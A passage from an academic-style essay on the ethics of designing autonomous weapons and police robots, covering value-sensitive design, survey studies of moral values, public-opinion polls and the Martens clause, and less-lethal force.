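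Arkin's governor takes its constraints from the same two sources, so engineers who followed Umbrello's proposal could end up building a governor. The two approaches are compatible here because value-sensitive design is a way to arrive at requirements, which a rule-checking component can then meet. The method should also investigate everything the rules leave open, but Umbrello's version does little of this. His empirical investigation mainly covers how companies make and test weapons, while Friedman's covers the people who will live with the technology. He also says that designers need to translate the value of proportionality into technical requirements, but does not show how.

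Two of his reasons for relying on these rules are weak. He writes that both the laws of war and the rules of engagement "are governed at the international level", so programming them would bring the weapons under international governance. The laws of war are governed internationally, but each force issues its own rules of engagement, and a commander can change them overnight. He also calls the two sets of rules "more than sufficient" for the battlefield. His later paper with Wood weakens that claim, because the riflemen facing tanks are lawful targets on one reading of the law and protected on another.

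Umbrello's proposal builds on *The Future of War* (Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis, 2019), a paper in the journal AI & Society. The three prefer law to moral theory because states have already agreed on the laws of war but are unlikely to agree on a moral theory. They cite a survey in which about 25% of philosophers favoured deontology (ethics based on duties), 23% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics. They would ban every autonomous weapon that lacks an agreed "moral programming" or that judges targets less well than a person, and they suggest doing this through a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

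The paper goes much further than Arkin, arguing that once robots can tell combatants from civilians, only robots should fight. It draws on the philosopher Joseph Nadeau, who argues that agents are responsible only for free actions, and that an action is free only if the agent had reasons for it beforehand. According to Nadeau, people seldom have such reasons and mostly invent them afterwards, while a robot running a theorem prover or a neural network always acts on reasons in its programming. He concludes that only robots can act ethically.

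The argument's weakest step is the inference that a programmed robot acts for reasons. A pressure plate also sets off a mine under conditions its makers fixed in advance, but nobody would say the mine acted for a reason. And if people act for reasons as rarely as the argument claims, courts could hardly ever hold soldiers responsible for war crimes, yet the paper proposes that robots follow laws that punish people for those crimes.

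In his later book *Designed for Death*, Umbrello treats many of the ethical problems of autonomous weapons as design problems and examines each weapon as part of a larger system. His doctoral thesis, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), connects military planning with engineering and proposes value-sensitive design as a way to keep people in control. This wider view improves on the 2019 proposal, which drew its requirements mainly from rules for the weapon's behaviour.

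### Values in sensors, thresholds and weights

The main criticism in Boshuijzen-van Burken's primer is that programming the law into a weapon does not address the values already built into the rest of it. Choosing cameras over microphones is an ethical decision, since a drone that cannot hear will miss a shout of surrender. Deciding whether the software should more readily mistake a civilian for a soldier or a soldier for a civilian is another. The primer also lists the weights the software gives to different sources of data, and battery life, since a drone with two minutes of power left cannot wait long for a better view.

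Boshuijzen-van Burken illustrates the point about thresholds with the video-calling program Zoom. Its virtual backgrounds support equality by letting people hide rooms that might reveal their income. But the software needed a certain contrast between a face and the wall behind it, and some darker-skinned users partly disappeared into the background. This threshold caused harm without anyone writing a discriminatory rule. Similarly, if a drone's software recognises civilians less reliably in one region's clothing, its governor could apply perfect rules and still put people in that region at greater risk.

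The primer also calls *The Future of War* inconsistent for rejecting the idea of neutral technology while treating a weapon as ethical once it follows the law. This criticism is only partly fair. *The Future of War* acknowledges in a footnote that designers always build in some values, and it calls for research on the values that current designs already contain. But it presents programming the law as a way to remove "the burden of value-laden programming" from manufacturers. That burden remains, because someone still has to choose the threshold at which a person counts as a combatant.

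A supporter of Arkin could reply that a governor's thresholds and weights are explicit, so reviewers can inspect them like any other rule. They can easily see, for example, that the damage table has no ceiling. But this kind of inspection is less likely to reveal that the device needs a microphone nobody thought of fitting. Value-sensitive design has an advantage here because its investigations cover the whole device.

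Value-sensitive design also covers the people around the weapon. The primer cites Merel Ekelhof's analysis of F-16 pilots, who often release a bomb without having collected or checked the intelligence about the target. They trust their superiors to have approved a lawful target, the aircraft's computer to suggest the right moment and the guidance system to steer the bomb. Designers who looked only at the final decision to fire would miss most of the points where a mistake could occur.

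### How can designers tell a value from a preference?

Value-sensitive design defines values broadly enough to include both an officer's wish for a cheap, quiet drone and a refugee's wish to stay alive. According to the primer, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) argue that without explicit ethical commitments, designers cannot distinguish genuine moral values from stakeholders' preferences. They may then build what the majority wants even if it severely harms a minority. For instance, a nation under attack might approve a lower certainty threshold for drones that operate over a border region where few of its voters live.

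Friedman and her colleagues give moral values a special place, connecting them with fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. They ask whether moral values should outweigh or even override other values, but leave that question to the designers of each project. They also hold that people everywhere share certain values, and present this as a finding of psychology and anthropology rather than a philosophical claim. A finding about what people value cannot by itself show that they are right to value it. According to the primer, a later book by Friedman and David Hendry names justice as one of three objective moral values that apply to every project. This answers part of the objection, but two designers may both endorse justice and still disagree about the border region.

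Another reply is to use several moral theories at once. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that different theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, and recommends a pluralist approach. Designers might count the dead on the road when they think about consequences, and ask whether the families had any warning when they think about duties. Using several theories should help designers notice more values, but they still have to choose when the theories conflict.

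Designers can check whether a preference reflects only a bias towards the status quo by using Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's Double Reversal Test, which Umbrello has recommended. Suppose officers insist that an operator should have 60 seconds to review a strike, and that either more or less time would be worse. Enemy jamming then uses up 20 of those seconds, so engineers restore the original time by having the drone request review 20 seconds earlier. When the jamming stops, operators have 80 seconds. If the officers would not want to go back to 60, they have a strong reason to think that 80 would have been better from the start. The test can expose a weak reason for a requirement, but a group that sincerely cares little about foreign civilians could easily pass it.

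For weapons, the law provides the best answer to Jacobs and Huldtgren's objection. Attacking civilians is impermissible even if most stakeholders favor it, so by starting with the laws of war, Umbrello gives the method a minimum standard it otherwise lacks. The objection still applies when designers decide how much restraint to build in beyond what the law requires.

### Who takes part?

Umbrello wants value-sensitive design to make autonomous weapons socially acceptable, yet he draws the values mainly from the military. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that this weakens his case, since one would expect society to accept weapons that reflect its own values. A worse problem is that soldiers and manufacturers are direct stakeholders with offices, budgets and a role in the project, while the people most likely to die are indirect stakeholders, often in another country.

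Umbrello's reason for this choice is practical. He expects companies and armed forces to ignore any process that asks them to spend time on abstract principles while their competitors move ahead. But the choice leaves civilians with no say in decisions the method is supposed to examine, such as the certainty threshold and the type of camera. Umbrello could reply that the laws of war already protect civilians, whoever attends the meetings, but those laws do not settle either decision.

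The primer cites the Martens clause as a legal argument for consulting the public. Under this clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people whom no specific treaty rule covers. Designers could learn about the public's values from meetings, political debates and social media. Boshuijzen-van Burken proposes a formal procedure for choosing participants critically. Surveys can reach more people, though their results depend on who answers and how researchers describe the weapon.

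She also suggests extracting values from published principles for artificial intelligence, but her four examples come from NATO and from defence bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia, so designers would again be drawing on the values of military stakeholders. None of her methods makes it likely that designers will hear from families on the enemy's side of the front. Advocates, such as aid workers who know the area or refugees from earlier wars, are probably the most realistic substitute. They would need some power over the requirements, since a project can easily record their views and still build the drone as planned.

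### Secrecy and the missing full cycle

Friedman's colleagues developed UrbanSim, their computer model of how cities grow, in public. They published its source code, plans and bug reports, and a traffic light in the laboratory, with a copy on the web, showed whether the latest version had passed its tests. Weapon designers cannot be this open. Security rules may prevent outsiders from discussing the actual sensors and thresholds, so they can discuss only general statements about dignity or trust.

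As remedies, the primer suggests discussing hypothetical cases and meeting groups of stakeholders separately so that classified information does not pass between them. Both help, but they make it hard for outsiders to check whether the real weapon reflects their views. Separate meetings also stop a general and a refugee from questioning each other. *The Future of War* recommends openness instead, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that secrecy slows military progress because it hides errors. This argument is a good reason to publish methods and test results, but a weaker one to publish exact thresholds, because an enemy who knew what made the drone hold fire could imitate it.

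Repeated cycles face obstacles besides secrecy. Defence purchases take years, so the people who did the conceptual work may have changed jobs before the engineers have anything to test. Public debate about these weapons is also so polarised that officers and campaigners may avoid meeting for fear of how others will label them.

These obstacles may explain why Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published case of designers carrying out all three investigations for an autonomous system. Such reports were scarce even for other technologies. She acknowledges that some engineers may have used the method without publishing the results, which is especially plausible for weapons.

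Her later work applies part of the method. For *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues had engineers, lawyers, ethicists and representatives of non-governmental organisations choose two systems, a bomb-dropping drone and a mine-clearing submarine, and draw up possible features for them. They then asked 1,980 Australians to choose among the features on a limited budget. Linking each value to a feature with a price improves on listing values in the abstract. But the choices were made in an online questionnaire, which could not show whether a feature would work as intended. The designers in the cookie project learned about rote consent only by trying out their design, and a weapon project would need trials with operators to make similar discoveries.

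### Does the method assume that the weapon should exist?

Boshuijzen-van Burken states that she assumes weapons, including autonomous ones, are not evil in themselves if a state uses them lawfully and to promote justice. The Australian government funded her primer through a defence research centre. Umbrello goes further and rejects a ban or moratorium because he thinks it would drive research to places where nobody could monitor or govern it. Someone who believes that no machine should ever select a person to kill would find that both treat the main question, whether such weapons are acceptable at all, as already settled.

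Friedman and her colleagues recognized this danger in technology generally. They quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. They asked what "electronic wizardry" would make a device safe, not whether they needed it at all. The same complaint applies to a project that hires ethicists to choose a drone's thresholds but doesn't let them question whether the drone is needed. Such a project may even make a bad weapon easier to sell, particularly if social acceptance is one of its aims.

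Supporters can reply that the method does not require this starting point. The primer says that ethicists and designers should first discuss why anyone would want an autonomous weapon. Friedman and colleagues argue that an alternative design can help critics even when officials resist, because it shows that the original proposal was not the only reasonable choice. In the road example, the alternative might be a drone whose pilot selects every truck. If it stopped nearly as many soldiers and killed far fewer families, the commander would struggle to explain why the autonomous version was necessary.

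Umbrello's argument against a ban is also weaker than it looks, because states that would secretly break a ban could equally ignore a voluntary design method. A treaty could at least give other states grounds to object. People who favour a ban can still support design work because it can reduce harm while diplomats negotiate. But the method can test whether a weapon should exist only if the people running the project can cancel it, and a manufacturer under contract to deliver the drone usually can't.

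## Asking people which values an armed robot should respect

Value-sensitive design requires designers to study what affected people value, but few researchers have done this for autonomous weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken credits Ilse Verdiesen with first suggesting the method for such weapons, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The Royal Netherlands Army posted Verdiesen to MIT to work on it.

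### A drone strike near Mosul

In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) began with a literature review, an online survey and interviews with six experts, who each chose three photographs to discuss. From these, she and her fellow researchers picked nine "values" to measure: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. She acknowledges that they made the final choice by judgment, without an objective method.

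Respondents read about an armed drone flying over a military convoy that is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed from behind a mountain range. It detects four people inside with large "weapon-shaped objects" and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four and five children playing near the road.

Each respondent read one of three versions. The first called the drone "Human Operated", the second called it autonomous, and the third added that the autonomous drone "independently deliberates between a series of options" before it decides to attack. The deaths were the same in every version. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" and "The drone is to blame for the action."

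Verdiesen emailed the survey to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on. She received 239 usable responses from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 from military personnel and 90 from civilian staff. All but 12 of the respondents were men. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports these results with those of a second study, which recruited 294 civilians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The table gives average scores for four of the statements. Where a group has the same range in both columns, its scores for all three versions fell within that range.

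| Statement | Defence staff, human-operated | Defence staff, autonomous | Online civilians, human-operated | Online civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29–31 | 29–31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| I trust the drone to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 40–43 | 40–43 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

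Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one, although both killed the same people. The defence staff also trusted the autonomous drone less and thought it showed less respect for human dignity. But every version scored well below 50 for dignity, so on average people did not think even the human-operated strike respected it. Neither group saw any difference between the drones in fairness or in the harm they did.

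The groups differed most over blame. The civilians blamed the autonomous drone much more than the human-operated one, while the defence staff blamed it slightly less. The wording may explain part of this, because some respondents may have counted the operator as part of a human-operated drone, and others may have thought it senseless to blame a machine that a person controls. In her pilot surveys, Verdiesen also asked whether the commander was to blame, but she dropped that question from the final survey, so the results can't show whether the defence staff shifted blame from the autonomous drone to a person.

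The defence staff saw the autonomous drone as more able to think, set goals and act freely than the human-operated one, even when the text did not mention deliberation. Verdiesen had expected military personnel to see an autonomous weapon as a mere tool.

Only 64 of the defence staff completed the human-operated version, compared with 96 for the plain autonomous one. Verdiesen suggests that people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons may have given up when they got the human-operated version, or that the software may have distributed the versions unevenly. If people gave up, the groups were no longer fully comparable, and some of the differences in the table may be due to who finished the survey.

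### What the scores can tell a designer

Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that some of the nine items are factors related to values rather than values themselves. Verdiesen and colleagues concede this about anxiety, which they call an emotion. Blame and support are also better described as reactions to the drone, and the statements about trust and confidence are almost identical.

A more serious problem for designers is that the survey measured how people judged the drone, not how much they cared about each value. Designers can tell from the score of 28 for dignity that respondents thought the drone failed to respect it, but not whether respondents would accept a slower or less effective weapon that respected it more, or what such a weapon would do differently.

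In her thesis, Verdiesen turned one value, accountability, into design requirements. She proposed that the weapon display its decision tree and the sensor images it had used, and that it let an independent body, such as a UN war tribunal, download any changes the algorithm had made to itself through learning. But accountability was not among the survey's nine items, so the answers gave no evidence on whether soldiers or civilians would find these features sufficient.

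Boshuijzen-van Burken also objects that the scenario is not neutral. A car speeding out from behind a mountain may bring back feelings of danger in soldiers who have served abroad but seem remote to an average Dutch civilian. The civilians in the second study were Mechanical Turk workers, who are mainly American, but the scenario was probably just as remote to them. This objection weakens comparisons between the two groups more than comparisons within each group, because everyone read about the same car. The most reliable result is therefore that both groups worried more about the autonomous drone.

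### Fourteen experts discuss a weapon

A survey records people's first reactions, which might change if they heard other views. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) tested this with a structured discussion. They invited 33 experts and 14 took part, including soldiers, researchers, policymakers, people from industry and someone from a non-governmental organisation. Two filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time or not at all, which left 12 usable results.

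In the scenario, an autonomous weapon protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. Before the online session, the participants wrote an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses from most to least acceptable. During the session, they marked which of 16 listed values each response promoted or threatened, discussed those values and ranked the responses again.

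| What the weapon does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identifies three enemy members by their faces, with 99% confidence, and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Also identifies the three by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
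| "None of the options is acceptable" | 6 | 6 |

After the discussion, only the two automatic attacks changed places in the group's ranking, and most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum suggest that the discussion may have influenced some of them unconsciously. But no comparison group ranked the responses twice without a discussion, so ordinary inconsistency could explain the change equally well. If the two attacks were nearly tied, one person reversing them would have been enough to change the group's ranking.

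The stable part of the ranking is more informative. Both times, the experts ranked every response that left the decision to fire with a person above the two in which the weapon fired by itself. "None of the options is acceptable" came last, but this does not show that the experts accepted automatic attacks, because anyone who would accept just a warning had to reject that statement.

The discussion also revealed a disagreement that was not visible in the ranking. An expert in computer vision considered 99% confidence too uncertain and no improvement, while military participants took the figure as a sign that the weapon was more reliable. A designer who noted only that both valued reliability would have missed this difference. The values the experts marked as relevant included safety, proportionality, accountability and meaningful human control, which means that a weapon's behaviour responds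 to human reasons and can be traced to a responsible person. Human dignity was also on the list, but the paper does not highlight it, although Verdiesen's 2019 article had presented it as common ground.

The scenario has no bystanders, so the experts never had to weigh the soldiers' safety against that of civilians. Verdiesen and Dignum decided against further sessions with lay people because they expected no additional qualitative data, but they accept that non-experts might choose different values and rank the responses differently.

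### Can polls reveal the public conscience?

The views of non-experts may also matter in law, because the Martens clause appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The clause dates from the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and also appears in Additional Protocol I. Boshuijzen-van Burken reports that some authors argue that fully autonomous weapons breach the clause, citing opposition from faith leaders, scientists, technology workers and civil society groups. The clause does not specify how to determine what the public conscience requires.

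Campaigners also cite polls. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and 21% supported it. Ipsos, a market research company, ran the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its earlier polls found 56% opposed in 2017 and 61% in 2018. Amnesty International reported that two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 thought the weapons would "cross a moral line" and 54% worried they would be "unaccountable".

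Such steady majorities are evidence of widespread unease, even if a campaign paid for the polls. An independent survey of 1,000 Americans, described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, also found 55% opposed. But opinion varies by country. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports 50% support in India and 41% in Israel, and 78% opposition in Turkey. If the clause refers to a single public conscience, it is unclear how a lawyer should account for a country where half the respondents support the weapons.

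*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) agrees that the clause gives the public a say, but warns that the design of many polls can bias the answers. Experiments show that the details of a scenario can change people's views. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"* summarises one in which people at first disliked autonomous weapons but came to favour them when the scenario said the weapons were less likely to misidentify targets. Mentioning the commander's responsibility or the indignity of automated killing made little difference.

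For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

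The respondents in these experiments were reacting to a risk of mistakes that the experimenters had supplied. Their answers could mean that the public mainly objects to mistakes and would find an accurate enough weapon morally acceptable, but a designer could not honestly promise the same level of risk for a real weapon without measuring its errors in realistic conditions.

A more recent survey found greater acceptance of autonomous weapons than the campaign's polls did. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. One was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). This system received the lowest average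 rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

The wording probably helped, since the item described a defensive system attacking "enemy units" and did not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people were less willing to accept the autonomous system if they agreed more strongly with moral objections, such as the view that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But people's belief that AI benefits society predicted their answers about four times as strongly. Their answers may therefore partly reflect how they feel about chatbots and other everyday AI, which makes them weaker evidence of moral convictions about killing.

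The *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) from ARI, a US advocacy group, combined two issues in one question. It asked whether the US military should adopt safeguards to prevent the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". Sixty-six per cent answered "definitely" or "probably" yes. Someone who objected only to surveillance could have given the same answer as someone who objected only to autonomous weapons.

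Polls can show that many people are uneasy about machines that kill without human control, but the results depend too much on how the questions are worded to establish by themselves that the Martens clause forbids such machines.

### What should a designer do when groups disagree?

Boshuijzen-van Burken cites the researcher Seth Baum, who argues that designers must decide whose ethical views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them before building society's views into a machine. Designers still face these decisions when software learns its ethics from people, because they choose which people it learns from.

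Suppose the designers of the drone above the road hold a vote among 60 soldiers and 40 refugees. The soldiers want it to attack trucks when it is 90% certain of the target, and the refugees want it to stay away from the road. The soldiers win, but they would have lost if the designers had invited 40 soldiers and 60 refugees. The designers can't average the answers either, because there is no midpoint between a certainty threshold and a ban on flying there.

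Designers can first separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The dispute over 99% confidence was partly factual. If engineers measured how often the software was wrong when its stated confidence was 99%, the soldiers and the computer-vision expert might agree on how reliable it was. They could still disagree about who should bear the remaining risk.

Designers can also look for choices that several groups support for different reasons. The defence staff and online civilians in Verdiesen's studies worried less about the human-operated drone, the experts preferred a weapon that asks permission, and all nine publics in Jungherr and colleagues' survey gave their lowest rating to the fully autonomous lethal system. A designer who requires a person to approve each strike therefore doesn't have to decide which of these groups counts most. The groups may stop agreeing when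 requiring approval has serious drawbacks, for example when enemy jamming cuts the link and soldiers under attack have to wait.

Boshuijzen-van Burken lists "value dams and flows" among the techniques of value-sensitive design. Designers rule out features that even a small group strongly opposes (dams) and favour features that many people like (flows). This would protect the refugees from being outvoted. But enemy soldiers strongly oppose any weapon aimed at them, so designers who applied the technique to everyone could never build one. Designers still have to decide whose objections can block a feature. Civilians whom the feature could kill probably have the strongest claim, since they bear the greatest risk and have no part in the fighting.

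### Did anyone ask the people under the drones?

By that standard, the surveys mostly questioned the wrong people. Verdiesen set her scenario near Mosul, but her respondents came from north-western Europe and the United States. About a third of the experts in the 2022 study had seen war or been in a conflict zone, but the researchers chose them for their professional knowledge. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey the public in Ukraine or any other active conflict zone. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) lists 26 countries, including Israel and Russia but not Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen or Ukraine.

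Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned new report* describes an older, broader poll of over 1,000 people in 54 countries, with responses in 14 languages. Some respondents may have lived through a war, but the organisers did not have representative samples from all the countries, and an average of about 20 people per country is too few to show much about opinion in any one of them.

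People in a war zone might well answer differently, though they would not necessarily be more opposed. A Ukrainian might welcome an autonomous drone that stops a Russian assault but reject the same drone over their own town. A useful survey would therefore have to specify who operates the weapon and where. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that answers may depend on how much people trust their government's use of force, which varies widely between countries.

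Interviewing people during a war is dangerous, and people living under occupation may not feel free to answer. Researchers could interview people who have fled, or return after the fighting ends. For example, they could repeat Verdiesen's experiment with people who lived in Mosul during the fighting. Those respondents would know the danger of such a road as well as the soldiers do, but they might think first of the five children playing beside it.

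## Designing for less lethal force, in war and in policing

Rules and thresholds are meant to stop a robot from attacking the wrong people. A designer can also limit the harm to people it attacks by mistake by giving it a weapon that seldom kills. Suppose the drone above the road carried, instead of a missile, a device that stalls a truck's engine. In the earlier calculation, its software wrongly cleared 45 family trucks for attack. A missile would probably kill most of those families. The device would leave them stranded on a dangerous road, but most of them would survive. This protection doesn't depend on a better camera or on anyone's decision in the moment. The military disadvantage is that the soldiers in the troop trucks would survive too and could walk to the front.

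### A window of permitted effects

According to Royakkers and Orbons (2015), in *Design for Values in the Armed Forces*, armies became interested in nonlethal weapons after the Cold War because Western forces increasingly worked among civilians on missions to stabilise conflicts, where they needed to prevent casualties. Royakkers and Orbons describe a nonlethal weapon as having a "window" of permitted physical effect. The effect must be strong enough to make a person comply, which serves the value of control, but too weak to cause serious injury or death, which serves the value of protecting life and health. Designers try to stay inside the window by limiting, for example, the electric charge, the force of an impact or the concentration of a gas.

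The remotely operated robots in the same chapter serve other values. They keep soldiers at a safe distance, which reduces deaths and traumatic stress on their own side, and they are meant to make forces more efficient, but none of this protects the people they are used against. A robot with a nonlethal weapon could both keep its operator safe and limit the force used on the target, but the designer has to provide for each separately.

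It is hard to choose a level of force that stops everyone without killing anyone, because people's bodies differ. Gas that drives a fit young man out of a building may suffocate an old man with asthma. A baton round, a solid rubber or plastic projectile, may bruise an adult's thigh but fracture a child's skull, and it hits harder at five metres than at forty. If the dose needed to stop the most resistant person could kill the most vulnerable, no single setting is both effective and safe for everyone, and the designer has to decide whether to accept some failures or some deaths.

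A robot could reduce the risk of killing someone by measuring the distance and lowering the force of the shot, but it could not detect a weak heart. *Policing Police Robots* (Joh, 2016) reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which police used Tasers, which disable people with an electric shock. Some cases involved improper use, and in others the victims had unknown physical vulnerabilities. The shock may not have caused every death, but these deaths help explain why many people prefer the term "less lethal".

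Users can also defeat the limits that designers set. Royakkers and Orbons argue that real missions expose the values built into military systems to "counteraction and annihilation". They cite a Human Rights Watch report on protests in Cairo in November 2011, when tear gas asphyxiated some protesters and rubber bullets, deliberately fired at heads and necks, blinded or injured others. Aiming software that blocked shots above the waist could have prevented many of the head injuries, unless officers could switch it off. The software could have done little about the gas, because the dose a person breathes depends on the wind, the space and how quickly they can leave.

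Their example from Northern Ireland concerns a harm the window does not measure. Research on the Troubles, the conflict there from the late 1960s to 1998, found that violence against British soldiers often followed soon after baton rounds were fired. The correlation doesn't prove that the baton rounds provoked the violence, since soldiers probably fired them where tension was already high. But a weapon could stay within its physical limits and still make a conflict worse, which a designer who counted only injuries would miss.

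### Police start with the least force

Unlike a military operation, policing can never have killing as an aim. Under the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress adopted in Havana in 1990, officers must try nonviolent means first as far as possible. Any force must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to a legitimate objective. Officers may use firearms against people only in response to grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

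These rules reverse the order of the search in Arkin's governor, which starts with the most effective weapon. Suppose a man with a knife is threatening someone in a locked room, and a police robot has the four options below. The figures are invented.

| Option | Chance of ending the threat | Likely harm to the man |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to him | 50% | None |
| Pull the knife away with a magnet | 60% | Perhaps a cut hand |
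| Use a Taser | 80% | Pain, with a small risk of death |
| Shoot him | 95% | Serious injury or death |

The governor's search would start with the gun, and the robot would use it if the settings allowed the expected harm. Under the police rules, the robot would start by talking. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the first three would all fail in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and the robot would then need the gun.

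That result assumes there is time for every attempt. If the man is about to stab someone, the robot may have time for only one, and somebody has to decide whether a 60% chance is good enough when another person's life depends on it. Starting from the least force doesn't remove the need for judgment, but it makes the robot take harm to the suspect into account, whereas under proportionality in war, only harm to civilians counts.

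### The "deadly design problem"

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2016) asks whether anyone could build a robot that follows such rules by itself, which he calls the "deadly design problem". Designers normally try to make robots less likely to hurt the people around them, but the designer of an armed police robot must decide when it should hurt people on purpose.

In a longer draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), Asaro first asks which rules a designer should follow. Police standards in the United States vary between states and cities, and he argues that many fall below international standards. In his view, a designer may follow local rules that are stricter than the international standard but not looser ones, because a robot built to looser rules would help violate people's rights.

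Asaro derives four conditions for police force from the Basic Principles and a related UN code. The force must be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave bodily harm, directed only at the person posing the threat, and proportionate, and the police must be accountable to the public for it. The first condition suits firearms, but it is stricter than what the Basic Principles require for lesser force. For example, they allow police to use minimum force to disperse an unlawful but peaceful assembly where avoiding force is not practicable. A robot carrying only a net might therefore be legally allowed to use force in more situations than Asaro's summary suggests.

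To judge whether force is necessary, the robot would have to recognise a weapon. American toy guns must have orange tips, but people can remove the tips, and police have shot people holding toys. Almost any object can also serve as a weapon, but a hammer or a crutch becomes one only when somebody uses it that way, so the robot would have to understand what the person intends as well as what the object is.

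People disagree about what movements mean, even when they watch the same recording. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991. Experts analyzed the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle, as he lay on the ground being struck, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. A robot trained on footage labelled by those experts would learn to classify similar movements as threats. Asaro suggests that the public's reading of gestures may be a better standard than the professionals', because people need to know which of their movements the police will treat as dangerous.

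Some people also cannot respond as a robot's designers might expect. Police have shot a deaf man who did not follow spoken orders, and someone having a seizure or a delusional episode may seem uncooperative. When a suspect does surrender, the robot must detect this and reduce its force at once. Asaro accepts that people might exploit this by pretending to surrender, but thinks the robot must give every suspect the chance to surrender.

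The robot would then have to predict what would happen if it did nothing. Asaro expects machines to become good at predicting how objects move, but not how individual people will act. Statistics might show that 70% of people who behave in a certain way go on to attack, without showing whether a particular person will. The robot can also provoke the attack it predicts. If it points a weapon at a frightened man, he may lash out, and the log will then appear to confirm the prediction.

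One of his arguments is that better technology is a reason for less violence. A robot that could assess a threat well enough to justify force could often work out another way to stop it, such as blocking a blow, shielding the victim or taking the weapon. This is persuasive when a strong robot is standing next to a man with a club, but less so when the man is across the street with a rifle, because a robot that can calculate a bullet's path may still be unable to stop the bullet.

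Asaro asks researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people, and to consider codes and laws that would prohibit them. His technical reasons have weakened since 2016, as software has become much better at understanding speech and images. His moral objections, which don't depend on accuracy, are that a machine acting on statistical tendencies treats a person as an object, and that some mistakes allow no appeal. An explanation can't undo a shooting, whereas a driver caught by a speed camera can explain afterwards that he was taking a woman in labour to hospital.

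The point about appeals is strongest for guns and weakest for devices such as the magnet, since the police can return a knife they took by mistake. Asaro says that injury and the loss of dignity can also be irrevocable. That is true of a blinding or a broken skull, but hardly of every use of force. His moratorium is better justified for weapons that are likely to cause lasting injury than for every way a police robot might restrain someone.

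### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known police cases involve no machine judgment. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded several others. After negotiations broke down, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it to him by remote control and detonated the charge. Joh describes this as the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The robot was not designed to hurt anyone, but police made it lethal by adding an explosive, so a designer who wants to keep a robot nonlethal has to consider what users could attach to it.

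According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), even when force is used by remote control, a court would still ask whether the person posed an imminent threat and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) a few days after the Dallas killing judged that it met a standard of this kind. The police chief said his officers "saw no other option". But a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva points out that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually also deliver tear gas or a stun grenade.

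Nobody can know whether gas would have ended the standoff, and a failed attempt might have given Johnson time to shoot someone else. But the robot let police try something without sending an officer towards him, so killing him was harder to justify as the only option. A department that had prepared a nonlethal payload beforehand could have chosen to use it. The Basic Principles call for this kind of preparation in recommending that governments equip police with a range of weapons.

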